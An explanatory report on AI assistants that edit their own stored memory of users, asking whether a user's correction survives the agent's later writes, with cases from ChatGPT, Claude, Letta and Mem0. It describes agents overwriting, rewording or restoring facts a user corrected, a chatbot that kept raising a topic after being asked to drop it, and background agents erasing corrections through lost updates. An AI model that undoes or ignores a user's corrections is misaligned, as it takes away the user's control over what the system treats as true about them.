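# Self-editing agent memory and whether user corrections survive the agent's own writes

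## How an assistant writes its own memory and how a user corrects it

Agent memory is text about a user and their past work that an AI assistant stores outside its language model and adds to the model's input in later conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have some form of it. Each stored item, such as "The user lives in Leeds", is called an entry. In ChatGPT and Claude, the model itself adds, changes, merges and deletes many of the entries, often without the user asking. Researchers call such a system an agent, meaning a language model that a program runs repeatedly and that can use tools, in this case tools for editing stored text.

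Users can correct what the agent has written to its memory, but whether a correction survives depends on what the agent writes next.

### Why a language model needs stored memory

A language model keeps no record of past conversations. It produces each answer from the text in its input, so the application around it has to supply anything from an earlier conversation, as Kumari explained in *AI amnesia* (2026). Resending every past message would be the simplest remedy, but the model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once.

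*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens at once (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), or roughly 140 chat messages. GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens, or about 2,600 messages. The paper also noted that the computation required rises with the square of the input's length, and that models make poor use of very long inputs. Gemini 3 accepts a million tokens, but one user's emails and photos often exceed even that by orders of magnitude, according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of the feature that lets Gemini draw on them. The system therefore still has to select what to include in the model's input.

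### The MemGPT design

MemGPT, developed by Packer and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, is based on an idea from operating systems. A computer can run programs larger than its working memory by moving data between that memory and the disk as needed. MemGPT does the same with text, and the language model does most of the moving.

The model's input has three parts. The first is a set of fixed instructions that explain the memory system and list the functions the model can use. The second is the working context, a small, fixed-size block of text that holds key facts about the user and the agent's persona. The third is a queue of recent messages, which starts with a running summary of older ones. Two databases sit outside the input. Recall storage holds the messages of every conversation, and archival storage holds text of any length that the model saves there.

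The model can change the working context only through a function call, which most developers now call a tool call. It outputs the function's name and the text to add or replace. A program checks the call, runs it, and adds the result, including any error message, to the model's input. If a user mentions a birthday, for example, the model may call a function that appends "Birthday is February 7" to the working context. The program checks only the form of the call and leaves the truth of the text, and whether the user would agree with it, to the model. Packer and colleagues describe memory edits in MemGPT as "entirely self-directed".

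When the input reaches a threshold, 70 per cent of the window in the paper's example, the program warns the model, which can then select important information to save. When the window is full, the program removes a batch of messages from the queue, perhaps half a window's worth, and replaces the running summary with a new one made from the old summary and the removed messages. Those messages remain indefinitely in recall storage, where the model can search them. If a user's correction changes only the working context, the original message therefore stays in place.

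The design clearly helped with recall. In one test, an agent had to answer a question about a topic from one of five earlier conversations. GPT-4 with a summary of those conversations answered 32.1 per cent of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with MemGPT answered 92.5 per cent correctly. Part of the gap arose because only MemGPT could search the full history. The test provides little evidence about corrections, because the people who wrote the conversations had instructions to play one consistent persona throughout and so had little reason to take anything back.

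Letta's agent framework still uses this approach. The working context is now a set of labelled memory blocks that the agent can edit unless a developer makes them read-only.

### Three ways in which entries come about

**Tool calls during the conversation.** MemGPT uses this method, and so does ChatGPT, which has a tool named *bio* that stores, updates and deletes entries. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the tool's use in the chat histories of 80 people, who had requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it. They found 2,050 entries. In conversations where the tool wrote anything, it did so about once in every eleven exchanges. Users had asked for only 84 of the entries, or 4 per cent, and the model had written the rest on its own initiative. The researchers recognised requests by trigger words such as "remember"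 and "forget", so they would have missed requests phrased in other words. The true share of user requests may therefore be somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher for users to have requested most of the entries.

According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now adds topics to memory as the user chats. It used to summarise conversations after they ended.

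Some applications extract memories after a message or conversation is complete, using a separate model call whose only task is to turn the text into candidate entries. Mem0, a memory library for developers, relies on such calls. Because a different call generates the reply, the user may see no sign of a mistaken entry there.

In background consolidation, a model reviews existing memory entries, often together with old conversations, and merges, rewrites or prunes the entries. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming" and introduced it in April 2025 as a way for ChatGPT to curate memories from chat history. The company had found that entries written during a conversation depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip in July, and went stale. An older form of Claude's memory, which a few organisations still have, updates a synthesis of the user's chats every 24 hours, according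 to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. MemGPT already allowed for something similar, with timed events that start the agent when no user is present.

Consolidation matters a great deal for corrections because it works on finished entries when the user is not there to object. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, information that ChatGPT derives from chat history can change as the system revises what is most useful to remember, while a memory the user explicitly saved is supposed to be more stable.

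### A mistaken entry

Suppose a parent asks an assistant about the symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) because a teacher has suggested that her daughter might have it. The assistant stores the entry "The user has ADHD". Some weeks later, the parent asks for help planning her week and receives advice for people with attention difficulties. She looks for the reason, finds the entry, and corrects it to say that she does not have ADHD and was asking about her daughter.

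The parent is fictional, but the mistake is familiar. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report of May 2026, describes almost exactly this sequence, from a question about a child's ADHD to productivity advice for the parent. The report presents it as a typical case but doesn't name anyone it happened to. The evidence for the general pattern is firmer. Venkatachary reports that Google saw its system attribute a family member's interests to the user in testing, and gives the example of a person who buys heavy metal tickets for a brother and then gets concert suggestions. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, adds the case of a father whose many photos from a golf course suggest that he loves golf, when he goes there for his son.

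Health information is a partial exception, since both Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep it out of memory. Claude does not store health topics by default, but a user can switch them on, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves one. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store health details unless the user asks. Even so, Dash and colleagues found health information in the ChatGPT memories of 35 per cent of their participants. That figure is approximate because they labelled the entries with GPT-4o, whose labels matched those of human annotators 74 per cent of the time on a sample. The parent's entry could therefore arise in ChatGPT despite the training, or in Claude if she had allowed sensitive topics.

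Most entries are better founded than hers. Dash and colleagues judged that 84 per cent of the entries in their data rested directly on what the user had provided. In the remaining 16 per cent, the model added something of its own, though these entries are not necessarily false.

### Who performs the correction

The parent has several courses open to her, and they differ in who changes the stored text.

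The parent can correct the assistant in conversation. OpenAI invites users to do this, and Woodward suggests the same remedy for the father at the golf course, who can tell Gemini that he does not like golf. The user supplies the correction, but the agent writes it to memory, choosing which entry to change and how to word it. If the parent types "I don't have ADHD", the agent may store that sentence without mentioning her daughter, or it may apologise and store nothing. ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a saved memory, which at least gives the parent a chance to check.

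She can also make a direct edit by changing the stored text herself. In Claude, she opens the memory settings, selects the topic, and types over the mistake, and the application stores her words as she wrote them. Anthropic tells users that a fix in one topic applies to every conversation from then on. ChatGPT allows the same for individual saved memories, where the controls are available. In its newer memory summary, she highlights a passage or fills in a text field, and submits a correction. ChatGPT continually updates this summary, so her correction may be closer to a message to the agent than to an edit of the text. It is unclear from OpenAI's help page who rewrites the passage.

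If the parent wants no entry at all, she can delete it on the settings page, where the application removes it, or ask the assistant in chat to forget the matter, in which case the agent removes it. Both routes leave the source record (the chat, file or email the entry came from) unchanged. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and then to check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat does not remove the entries Claude made from it, and may not remove those ChatGPT made. Deletion is also limited as a correction because it removes the false statement without replacing it, and leaves no sign in the list of entries that the parent objected.

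The mildest option is to ask the assistant not to bring the subject up. ChatGPT has a control labelled "Don't mention this again", which, according to OpenAI, reduces future references to the information but leaves its source unchanged. The Hindustan Times article reports that Google has introduced a feature with a similar purpose. When the user presses a button, the application records the request, but when she asks in conversation, the agent has to record it. Either kind of request is about how the assistant uses the information and does not correct a false entry.

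The same article describes such a request going wrong. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot that he and his wife had separated so that it would leave her out of the plans for a trip. The chatbot then linked his busy schedule, and later a frustrating day at work, to the divorce. He told it that he had not wanted its views on the divorce at every chance, and by his account it "wouldn't let go of it". His account alone cannot show whether the system failed to store his request or stored it and ignored it.

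### Corrections and updates

Del Rosario's first message to the chatbot was an update, because the old entry was true when the assistant wrote it but had since become outdated. Packer and colleagues illustrate self-editing memory with a similar case. A user who has mentioned a boyfriend named James later reports that the two have broken up, and the agent replaces "Boyfriend named James" with "Ex-boyfriend named James". The parent's message, by contrast, is a correction in the strict sense, because she never had ADHD.

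The difference affects how a system should treat old records. For James, it is enough to use the newest statement. The same rule can fail the parent. If a background process rereads her original chat and draws the same wrong conclusion, the error will have a later date than her correction, so the system will keep the error. Messages about James as a boyfriend remain accurate for the time when the user sent them. The parent's question about symptoms is accurate too, but a model could misread it the same way each time it rereads the chat.

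Companies do not draw this line sharply for users. OpenAI gives a single instruction for "incorrect or outdated" information, and Anthropic's example of a fix is a company's old name, which is an update in the sense used here. The user's wording may not help the agent much in telling a correction from an update either. The user in the MemGPT example reports the breakup with the word "actually", which would also fit a correction. A corrected entry can still need an update later, as it would if a doctor diagnosed the parent herself next year.

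### Four ways in which a correction can fail

Suppose the user's correction has changed the stored entry to "The user's daughter may have ADHD; the user does not." The agent's next write may come minutes or months later, and four things can still go wrong.

| Failure | What it means | In the parent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | The agent replaces the corrected entry with other content. | The parent mentions two missed deadlines, and the agent replaces the entry with "The user has trouble concentrating". |
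| Reinterpretation | The agent rewords the corrected entry so that its meaning changes. | A background process shortens the entry to "The user is dealing with ADHD". |
| Restoration | A fact that the user corrected or deleted returns. | A model reads the original chat again and adds a new entry, "The user has ADHD". |
| Correction stored but not used | The corrected entry stays in memory, but the assistant answers as if it were absent. | The entry is intact, and the parent's next weekly plan again assumes that she has attention difficulties. |

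How a user corrects a memory affects how the correction can fail. If the user deletes an entry, the assistant has nothing to overwrite or reword, but the fact can return from the original chat if that chat still exists. If the user asks the assistant not to mention something, the underlying information may remain unchanged, so the correction depends almost entirely on the assistant following the request.

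The failures also differ in how easily the parent could notice them. Overwriting, reinterpretation and restoration all alter the store, so she could find them on her settings page if it showed everything. However, OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details. A correction that is stored but not used is harder to detect, because the entry looks right and only the answers are wrong. Venkatachary lists "overlooking corrections" among the known limitations of Google's system and gives the example of a user who tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak, then gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The user can't tell from that recommendation whether the correction was never stored or was stored but not used.

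Correcting a memory entry is one of the few ways an ordinary user can change what an assistant treats as true about them. This matters for human control of AI systems, because if the assistant can undo the correction, the user depends on it to keep the change.

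## The case for letting the agent decide what its memory says

In one view of agent memory, the agent has authority over every entry, including those a user has corrected. It may reword, merge or drop entries whenever it judges that doing so would make the memory more useful. OpenAI's current memory system for ChatGPT and agents built with Letta both come close to this view.

One reason to let the agent decide what its memory says is that people pay little attention to a list of facts about themselves. Users had asked for only 4 per cent of the ChatGPT memory entries that Dash and colleagues examined, so a memory containing only requested entries would be almost empty. The figure covers how entries are created, not how they are maintained, but people who rarely ask for an entry seem unlikely to go back and revise one.

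Memory entries go out of date even if they were correct when written. An entry about a birthday party next Saturday is wrong by Sunday, but the user has no reason to open a settings page. Such entries accumulate in a fixed list for as long as the user keeps the account. A model that rereads the conversations can detect that Saturday has passed. It can also pick up facts that the user mentioned but never thought to save.

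The argument also applies to corrections. Suppose the assistant that wrongly stored "The user has ADHD" also stored that the parent needs her tasks in short blocks and loses track of appointments. She corrects the first entry but doesn't know about the other two. A rule protecting her edit would preserve that correction but leave the other entries wrong. An agent free to rewrite everything could find the other entries based on the same mistake and correct them too.

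For self-editing memory to work, the agent has to recognise a user's correction, give it more weight than the chats that suggested otherwise, and do both every time it rewrites its memory.

### How "dreaming" differs from saved memories

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 post that introduced ChatGPT's current memory system, compares using saved memories to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Each note stays the same until it is edited.

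The background process called dreaming synthesises what OpenAI calls ChatGPT's memory state from many of the user's conversations, and later conversations draw on it. Each run therefore works on the whole picture of the user and can change any sentence in it. The first version of dreaming supplemented the saved memories because it was never good enough to replace them. OpenAI's comparison of its systems lists the 2026 version as dreaming alone. The company also cut the computation needed to serve free users about fivefold, which allowed it to plan a rollout to them too.

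OpenAI illustrates the benefit with a user who asks for a dinner recommendation while visiting Singapore. The old kind of memory records that she is in Singapore and keeps that fact after she returns to California. When she asks at home for take-out that is still open, the assistant notes that it is just after five on Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests 24-hour restaurants there. With dreaming, the background process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and the assistant suggests places near her home that are open on Saturday evening.

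This is a good argument for background rewriting, but it concerns updates that are due simply because time has passed, which the agent can make without hearing from the user. The parent's statement that she does not have ADHD won't go out of date with time. She needs the next run to leave it alone, or at least keep its meaning.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI evaluates memory on three abilities:

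- **Recall.** The user asks a question that depends on an earlier fact, such as which flash equipment would suit "my photography setup", and the answer has to fit the camera she described before.
- **Preferences.** A vegetarian asks for help with meal preparation, and the suggestions have to be vegetarian.
- **Staying current.** The passage of time changes the right answer, as it does for the traveller who has come home.

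The company compared its 2024 system of saved memories, its 2025 system that combined saved memories with the first version of dreaming, and its 2026 system. It reports that the 2026 system is better at recalling relevant facts and applying preferences, and says dreaming brought a "substantial" gain on time-dependent questions.

OpenAI measured its own product here, though the direction of the results is easy to believe. It compared whole systems, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from rewriting. The 2024 system stored facts only when a strong cue prompted it to, so it had fewer to recall, and a system that merely stored more would also have improved on it. The time-dependent questions come closer to testing rewriting, because for those questions the old wording leads to the wrong answer.

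None of the three tests that OpenAI describes includes a user who corrects an entry, so a system could score well on all of them and still fail to preserve corrections. The closest they come is a preference such as "don't bring up Stan again", which doesn't dispute a fact. OpenAI does list correctness among the problems it built the system to address. A test of corrections would need a user who rejects a false entry, several rounds of background synthesis over chats that still contain the original misunderstanding, and then a question that the system would get wrong if it relied on the false entry.

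### Outside evidence: revising memory after each use

Most memory systems change what they hold only when new information arrives. In *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) built and tested REALM, a system that also changes its memory after each use. The idea comes from reconsolidation in neuroscience, the process in which a recalled memory becomes briefly changeable before it settles again.

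REALM stores memory as a graph. Each entry is a node representing an entity, an event, a longer episode or a general fact. Links between nodes carry a relation, such as "causes" or "supersedes", and a weight between 0 and 1. To answer a question, a language model picks some starting nodes and follows links from them until it judges that it has enough evidence. After the answer, a model reviews the retrieved nodes. It may add a link between two of them, or strengthen or weaken an existing one, and it assigns a confidence to each change. Strengthening turns a weight *w* into *w* + *c*(1 − *w*), where *c* is the confidence, so a link of weight 0.6 strengthened with confidence 0.5 rises to 0.8. Weakening lowers the weight towards a set minimum in the same way.

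The team then ran REALM with and without this last step on two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Adding the step raised accuracy from 73.96 to 75.97 per cent on LoCoMo, which asks many questions about each long conversation. On LongMemEval, which asks one question about each chat history, accuracy rose from 62.98 to 65.11 per cent. The gain was larger on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, which ask for the newer version of a fact about the user that has changed. Accuracy on these rose from 84.72 to 88.89 per cent.

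That last gain matters most here, but it is fragile. The two percentages fit 61 and 64 correct answers out of 72, so the difference may be only three questions. The set-up also favoured the revision step. LongMemEval has only one question per history, so Song and colleagues had other models write one to six practice questions from the session that held the relevant evidence, and REALM adjusted its links on those before it received the real question. A user's earlier questions will seldom prepare memory so well for the next one. The LoCoMo gain, about two percentage points, is more reliable because it needed no practice questions and persisted when the team shuffled the order of the questions.

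A more basic limit on what REALM can show is that its revision step changes only the links. The instructions forbid the model to edit an entry's content, so a corrected entry would keep its wording however often the system used it. REALM can reword an entry earlier, when new information arrives and the model chooses whether to add a node, merge the information into an existing one or skip it. Even then, the instructions allow the model to merge only if the new information introduces no contradiction or change of state, and require it to add a node when in doubt, because a wrong merge may lose information permanently. The parent's correction contradicts the old entry, so REALM should store it as a new node, which the model could then link to the old one as its replacement.

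Most of REALM's lead on knowledge updates was in place before any revision. Without the final step, it scored 84.72 per cent, against 74.40 for Zep, the best of the four rival systems on these questions, although some of the rival scores came from earlier papers. REALM was the worst of the five on questions about a user's preferences, with 36.66 per cent. The study gives modest support to the claim that a model can usefully reorganise memory by itself, but very little to letting the model rewrite the content of the entries.

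### How a Letta agent edits a block

Letta publishes its framework's code and documents its tools, so it is possible to follow an edit step by step. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, each block has a label, a description, a size limit and a value, which is the text itself. Letta recommends a block labelled `human` for facts about the user. The agent relies mainly on the description to decide what belongs in each block. Letta's *Base tools* lists three tools for changing the text:

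- `memory_insert` adds text at a chosen line of a block.
- `memory_replace` exchanges one passage for another. The agent has to supply the old passage exactly, down to the spaces, and gets an error if the passage occurs more than once. Replacing a passage with nothing deletes it.
- `memory_rethink` replaces the entire block with new text. Letta recommends it for condensing or reorganising, and advises against it for changing a single line.

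When the parent types that she does not have ADHD, the agent can call `memory_replace` with "The user has ADHD" as the old passage and her correction as the new one. The old passage must match exactly, which helps prevent the agent from changing the wrong sentence. `memory_rethink` has no such safeguard. The model rewrites the whole block, and anything it leaves out is gone from the block, so an agent using it to remove one duplicate could lose any other entry.

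As in MemGPT, the program lets the model choose the content of an edit. The program checks only the form of the call and whether a developer has made the block read-only, according to *Letta*, a review of the framework's source code last checked in May 2026.

A correction may also never reach memory. The *Changelog* for Letta Code, Letta's agent application, records a fix for a bug that sent users' corrections of the agent's behaviour to the company as product feedback instead of turning them into memory edits.

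In April 2025, Letta added a second agent to manage memory. Letta's *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) explains that an agent that talks and manages memory at once is slower and may be less reliable, and that memory built up bit by bit may become messy. The primary agent now talks to the user and has no tools for editing its memory blocks. A background agent, which Letta calls a sleep-time agent, edits them instead. Since nobody is waiting for its answer, developers can give it a larger and slower model. This strengthens the case for agent control, because the best available model can spend longer on memory. It also means that when the user corrects the primary agent, the sleep-time agent must record the correction.

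A person can change a block without going through either agent. Letta's API has a call that sets a block's value, and an application could build a settings page on it. The call replaces the entire value, even if the user changed only one word.

### How a background write can erase a correction

The memory now has two writers, and neither waits for the other. In the following sequence, the parent corrects her entry while the background agent is working.

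| Time | What happens | Stored text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | The background agent starts a review, and the program puts the block into its input. | "Prefers short answers. The user has ADHD. Likes brief replies." |
| 20:01 | The parent corrects the entry on a settings page, and the application replaces the block's value. | "Prefers short answers. The user's daughter may have ADHD; the user does not. Likes brief replies." |
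| 20:02 | The agent merges the two remarks about short answers. It calls `memory_rethink` with new text based on what it read at 20:00. | "The user has ADHD and prefers short answers." |

The agent has overwritten the correction and restored the false fact with a single call. Her statement was never in the agent's input, so the agent did not weigh and reject it, and a better model would have done the same. Programmers call this a lost update. Letta warns developers that when several processes change a block at the same time, the last write overwrites all earlier changes. The company advises making a block read-only if agents should not modify it, and changing blocks directly only where overwriting is acceptable.

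The example is hypothetical, but its timing is plausible. The background agent runs after the primary agent's turns, at intervals the developer sets. A user is most likely to open the settings page just after a bad answer, when a review may also be starting.

The more precise tools may not help. According to *Letta (MemGPT) Technical Research Report* (2025), the program saves an edit by comparing the agent's copy of each block with the stored one and writing the agent's copy if the two differ. AI coding tools compiled the report from the framework's code, so it is weaker evidence than Letta's own documentation. If the report is right, the program writes the agent's copy even when the two differ only because the user has just changed the stored text. An agent that used `memory_insert` to add a line about the parent's holiday could then erase her correction too, if it had loaded the block before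 she made it.

Saving the settings page can also erase something true that the agent added after the page loaded the block. A program could prevent both losses by refusing any write based on an outdated copy and making the writer read the block again. The agent would then at least see the user's correction before deciding what to do with it.

### What MemFS changes

Letta has since moved memory into text files in a repository managed by git, the version-control program that most software developers use. Letta's *MemFS* describes this system, which all Letta agents now use. Git stores each set of changes as a commit, with a message and an author, and keeps the earlier versions.

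Letta now records each edit to an agent's memory as a git commit. Each background agent works in a separate copy of the files, called a worktree, so it no longer writes to the text that the main agent is using. Several agents can therefore write at the same time, and the process that reviews recent conversations merges its copy back automatically, according to *Context Repositories*, Letta's announcement of the design. Before a larger reorganisation, the agent backs up the whole memory, according to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*.

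Under this system, the parent's correction can survive. When git merges two copies of a file, it compares both with the version they started from. If the background agent and the parent changed different parts of the file, git keeps both changes, including the correction that the memory block would have lost. If both changed the same line, git reports a conflict and whoever is merging has to choose.

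A third outcome is harder to spot. The agent, still working from the old chats, may write "The user has ADHD" into a different file. Git compares text without checking what it means, so the merge succeeds without a warning and memory now holds both the correction and the error.

If an agent removes a correction, the history keeps the earlier version, so the parent can in principle get it back, but the assistant keeps using the current files until someone restores it. She first has to notice a wrong answer, suspect memory, and find the commit that removed her words. She could then restore a backup, but an earlier version of Letta's *MemFS* describes that command as destructive because it overwrites the current state of memory, including any good entries written since the backup. A developer could use git to put back the one line, but few ordinary users would know how. Even after the line is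 restored, the next background review may read the same chats and remove it again.

The history shows what changed and when, but according to the code review of May 2026, it does not prove that an edit was faithful to the conversation behind it. Authorship can also be unclear. Letta's *Git-Backed Memory Repos*, a set of instructions for the agent, explains that the program configures the memory folder so that commits made there carry the agent's name. Git applies that setting to anyone who commits from the folder, so a user who edited a file there by hand and committed the change would appear in the history as the agent unless she changed the setting.

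### Who settles a merge conflict

Those same instructions have the agent decide what its memory says. The example is a conflict in `human.md`, the file about the user. The agent tries to upload its changes, but the server rejects them because its own version has changed in the meantime. The agent then downloads that version, and git marks where the two conflict. The agent looks at both, writes what the example calls the "final resolved content", and uploads the result. The instructions explain how to do each step but not which version to prefer, and they don't include asking the user.

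Letta has since moved this work away from the main agent. According to the Letta changelog, version 0.33.0 of Letta Code added a background worker that repairs git conflicts after the agent finishes its turn. *syncing-memory-filesystem* (2026), on the directory site skills.sh, reproduces newer instructions that tell the main agent to leave the memory files alone during a repair. An earlier release made Letta's program write to the same memory folder one write at a time. This prevents collisions, but a delayed write can still contain text composed before the user's correction.

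Letta provides a command that shows the differences between the local files and the server's version, so a person can resolve them by hand. That suits a developer at a terminal, but the parent, using an application built on Letta, would probably never learn that there had been a conflict.

A model that resolves a conflict is still better placed than the background agent in the table, because it has both sentences. According to one, the user has ADHD, and according to the other, her daughter may have it and she does not. Either could be wrong, and the later date does not settle which. To choose correctly, the model needs information showing that the second sentence came from the user herself.

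## The case for never overwriting an entry

If an agent's next write can erase a user's correction, one remedy is to let the agent add entries to memory but not change or remove existing ones. The agent then stores the correction alongside the mistake and cannot later delete it because of a misunderstanding.

Until April 2026, Mem0, a memory library for developers, used a language model to compare each new fact with the existing entries, and the model could rewrite or delete them. Mem0 then dropped this step, partly because the step sometimes destroyed information.

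### How the original Mem0 pipeline worked

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, described the original design, which ran after each exchange between user and assistant. A language model received the latest two messages, the ten before them and a summary of the whole conversation, and listed the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the program then fetched the ten existing entries closest to it in meaning. The model saw the new fact beside those entries and chose one of four operations:

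- **ADD** stores the fact as a new entry if memory holds nothing equivalent.
- **UPDATE** replaces an entry with a fuller or newer version.
- **DELETE** removes an entry that the new fact contradicts.
- **NOOP** changes nothing, because memory already holds the fact or the fact is irrelevant.

The choice was left to the model's judgement. In the paper's tests, that model was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap one.

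Mem0 includes the prompt for this step in its documentation so that developers can adapt it. The prompt instructs the model to delete an entry if a new fact "contradicts the information present in the memory". The model receives each existing entry as an identifier and a text, such as "0" and "Name is John". It isn't shown who wrote the entry, when, or on what evidence, so a user's correction looks the same as a guess the model made.

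A further problem is that the prompt's worked example of a deletion loses the new fact. Memory holds "Loves cheese pizza", and the new fact is "Dislikes cheese pizza". The sample answer deletes the old entry and adds nothing, so memory has no record of the user's view of cheese pizza. The paper's pseudocode also deletes the old entry without adding the new fact.

### The ADHD correction in the original pipeline

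Mem0's documents contain no case like the parent's, but these rules are easy to apply to one. Suppose memory holds "The user has ADHD", and she types that she doesn't have it and was asking about her daughter. The model extracts "Does not have ADHD", which contradicts the stored entry. If it follows the worked example, it deletes the false entry without storing her denial. The next time a model misreads one of her remarks, nothing in memory will contradict the mistake, and the model can add "The user has ADHD" again.

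The model could also choose UPDATE, because the prompt calls for an update when the new information on a topic is "totally different". The entry would then read "The user does not have ADHD; her daughter may", which is what she wanted. If she jokes some weeks later that her "ADHD brain" has lost the car keys again, the model may extract "Has ADHD", and the search may bring up the corrected entry. Under the prompt's rule, the model would then have to delete the corrected entry because the new fact contradicts it.

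A better model might recognise the joke while extracting facts, but it could not do so when choosing an operation, because by then it has only the extracted fact and the old entries. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026), who built a competing system, similarly argue that once a new value overwrites the old one, the system cannot tell a correction from what it corrected.

### The algorithm that only adds

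Mem0 released its new algorithm on 14 April 2026, according to Mem0's *Highlights* (2026). In *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), the company said it made the change because comparing new facts with old entries was slow and was "where context got destroyed". It said overwrites had sometimes erased key details, and deletions had sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The announcement does not give a rate for either.

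Mem0's new algorithm makes a single model call, which extracts facts and adds each one as a separate entry. In Mem0's example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco. With both cities in memory, an assistant can work out that "your old neighborhood" means the one in New York. The change also cut the typical extraction time from about two seconds to one.

Mem0's documentation confirms the change for both versions of the product. In the hosted version, "nothing is overwritten or deleted" during extraction, according to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide. The open-source guide describes the same design, and Mem0 has deprecated the setting that let developers supply their own update prompt. An outside review of the library's source code, also titled *Mem0* like the paper and last checked on 30 May 2026, confirms the change too. The reviewer found that the function for adding memories contained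 no model call that could choose UPDATE or DELETE. The old prompt was still in the code, but that function no longer used it.

In the company's own tests, accuracy on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions rose from 79.5 per cent with the old algorithm to 96.2 per cent with the April version. Mem0 added keyword and entity matching to its search at the same time, so the gain cannot be credited to the end of overwriting alone. Still, the result shows that a system can keep outdated facts and answer most questions about the current ones correctly.

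### What happens to the parent's correction now

Under the new algorithm, the parent's correction becomes a separate entry. When she later jokes about her ADHD brain, the model may add a reworded version of "The user has ADHD", but it can't overwrite her correction.

The original error also stays in memory, along with the parent's denial and perhaps the misread joke. A search to help with her weekly plan may return all three. Mem0 responds that its search ranks the most relevant and current information first. That works for the move to San Francisco, but in the parent's case the newest statement is the misread joke. Whether models pick the right version when a search returns both is a separate question with its own evidence.

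One of Mem0's results suggests that contradictions remain difficult. Mem0 ran the new algorithm on BEAM, a benchmark with histories of 1 million and 10 million tokens. At 1 million tokens, it reports 88.3 per cent on following preferences and 35.7 per cent on contradiction resolution, the lowest of the ten categories. Mem0 reports no BEAM score for the old algorithm, so the result doesn't show whether adding without deleting made contradictions harder to handle.

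The ban on overwriting covers only the extraction step. Mem0's *Keep Memories Accurate with Update* explains that an application can still replace an entry's text by calling the update function, unless a developer has marked the entry immutable. This could help the parent, because a settings page built on that function could replace the false entry with her own words instead of keeping both. But Mem0 also offers the function to agents as a tool for when a user corrects something, and an agent with that tool can also overwrite her correction.

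### Storing what the assistant said

The April release made a second change that affects corrections. The old algorithm often failed to store the assistant's statements, so if the assistant said it had booked a flight for 3 March, memory might contain nothing about the flight. Mem0 says the new algorithm stores such statements "with equal weight". Accuracy on LongMemEval questions about what the assistant had said rose from 46.4 to 100 per cent in the April version.

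Storing the assistant's statements causes trouble when they are wrong. Suppose the assistant tells the parent, before she has corrected anything, that it has split her week into short blocks because of her ADHD. Mem0 can store this as a new fact about her plan. The misunderstanding now has a second entry supporting it, though that entry is based only on the first. When the parent corrects "The user has ADHD", the entry about short blocks doesn't change, and the extraction step, which no longer deletes anything, won't remove it.

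Records of who said what could limit the damage. According to the code review, the model attaches an attribution to each fact it extracts, but authorship is not among the ranking signals that Mem0 lists, which are similarity of meaning, keywords, shared entities and, in the hosted version, time. The reviewer also found that the default records do not show which exact message an entry came from or whether a person had approved it.

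### Closing an old fact instead of deleting it

A system can keep an old entry but mark it as no longer current, rather than deleting it or leaving it active. Zep, a commercial memory service, does this with an engine called Graphiti, which stores facts as links in a graph, such as a link from a user to the city where she lives, and gives each link a period of validity. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti ends the old link's period of validity but keeps the link. Chhikara and colleagues had built something similar into a graph version of Mem0, which marked outdated relations as invalid so that the system could still reason about the past.

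Mem0 has since taken a step in this direction. Its hosted version now uses a key to link successive versions of a fact that can change over time, and it gives the previous version an end date when a new one is added, according to Mem0's *The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm Now Has Temporal Reasoning* (2026). In the company's tests, accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points on questions about time but fell by 2.6 points on knowledge-update questions, where an end date should help most.

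An end date suits an update better than a correction. "Lived in New York until January 2026" is true of someone who moved, but "Had ADHD until 3 March", the day the parent objected, is false because she never had it. An assistant asked about her medical history could repeat the error, and the stored dates would seem to confirm it. Databases can avoid this by recording separately when a fact was true and when the system stored it as true. Qin and Lu accept in *Memory of Memory* (2026) that such databases can in principle represent corrections, but find that agent memory systems built on the idea settle conflicts by timestamp.

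### How P-Mem separates a correction from an update

Qin and Lu, at the National University of Singapore, built P-Mem (short for Provenant Memory), a system that settles on one current value when new information arrives and keeps every value it replaces.

P-Mem files each fact under a key that names a subject and an attribute, such as the user's ADHD status. Under that key, it stores every value the fact has had, the messages that support each value, and links showing which value replaced which. For each new fact, a language model chooses one of six operations. The examples in the right-hand column apply these operations to the parent.

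| Operation | What P-Mem does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEPT | Makes the new value current and keeps the old one as *superseded*. | A doctor diagnoses the parent next year. |
| REJECT | Makes the new value current and keeps the old one as *contradicted*, meaning that it was wrong. | The parent says that she doesn't have ADHD and never did. |
| CONTEST | Leaves the old value current but flags it, and stores the new one as an alternative. | Her joke about an ADHD brain conflicts with her correction. |
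| RESOLVE | Makes one of the competing values current and marks the others as contradicted. | She explains that it was a joke. |
| REVOKE | Withdraws the current value and brings back the one before it, if there is one. | She takes back something she said without giving a new value. |
| NOOP | Keeps the current value and records the message as further support for it. | She repeats that only her daughter may have ADHD. |

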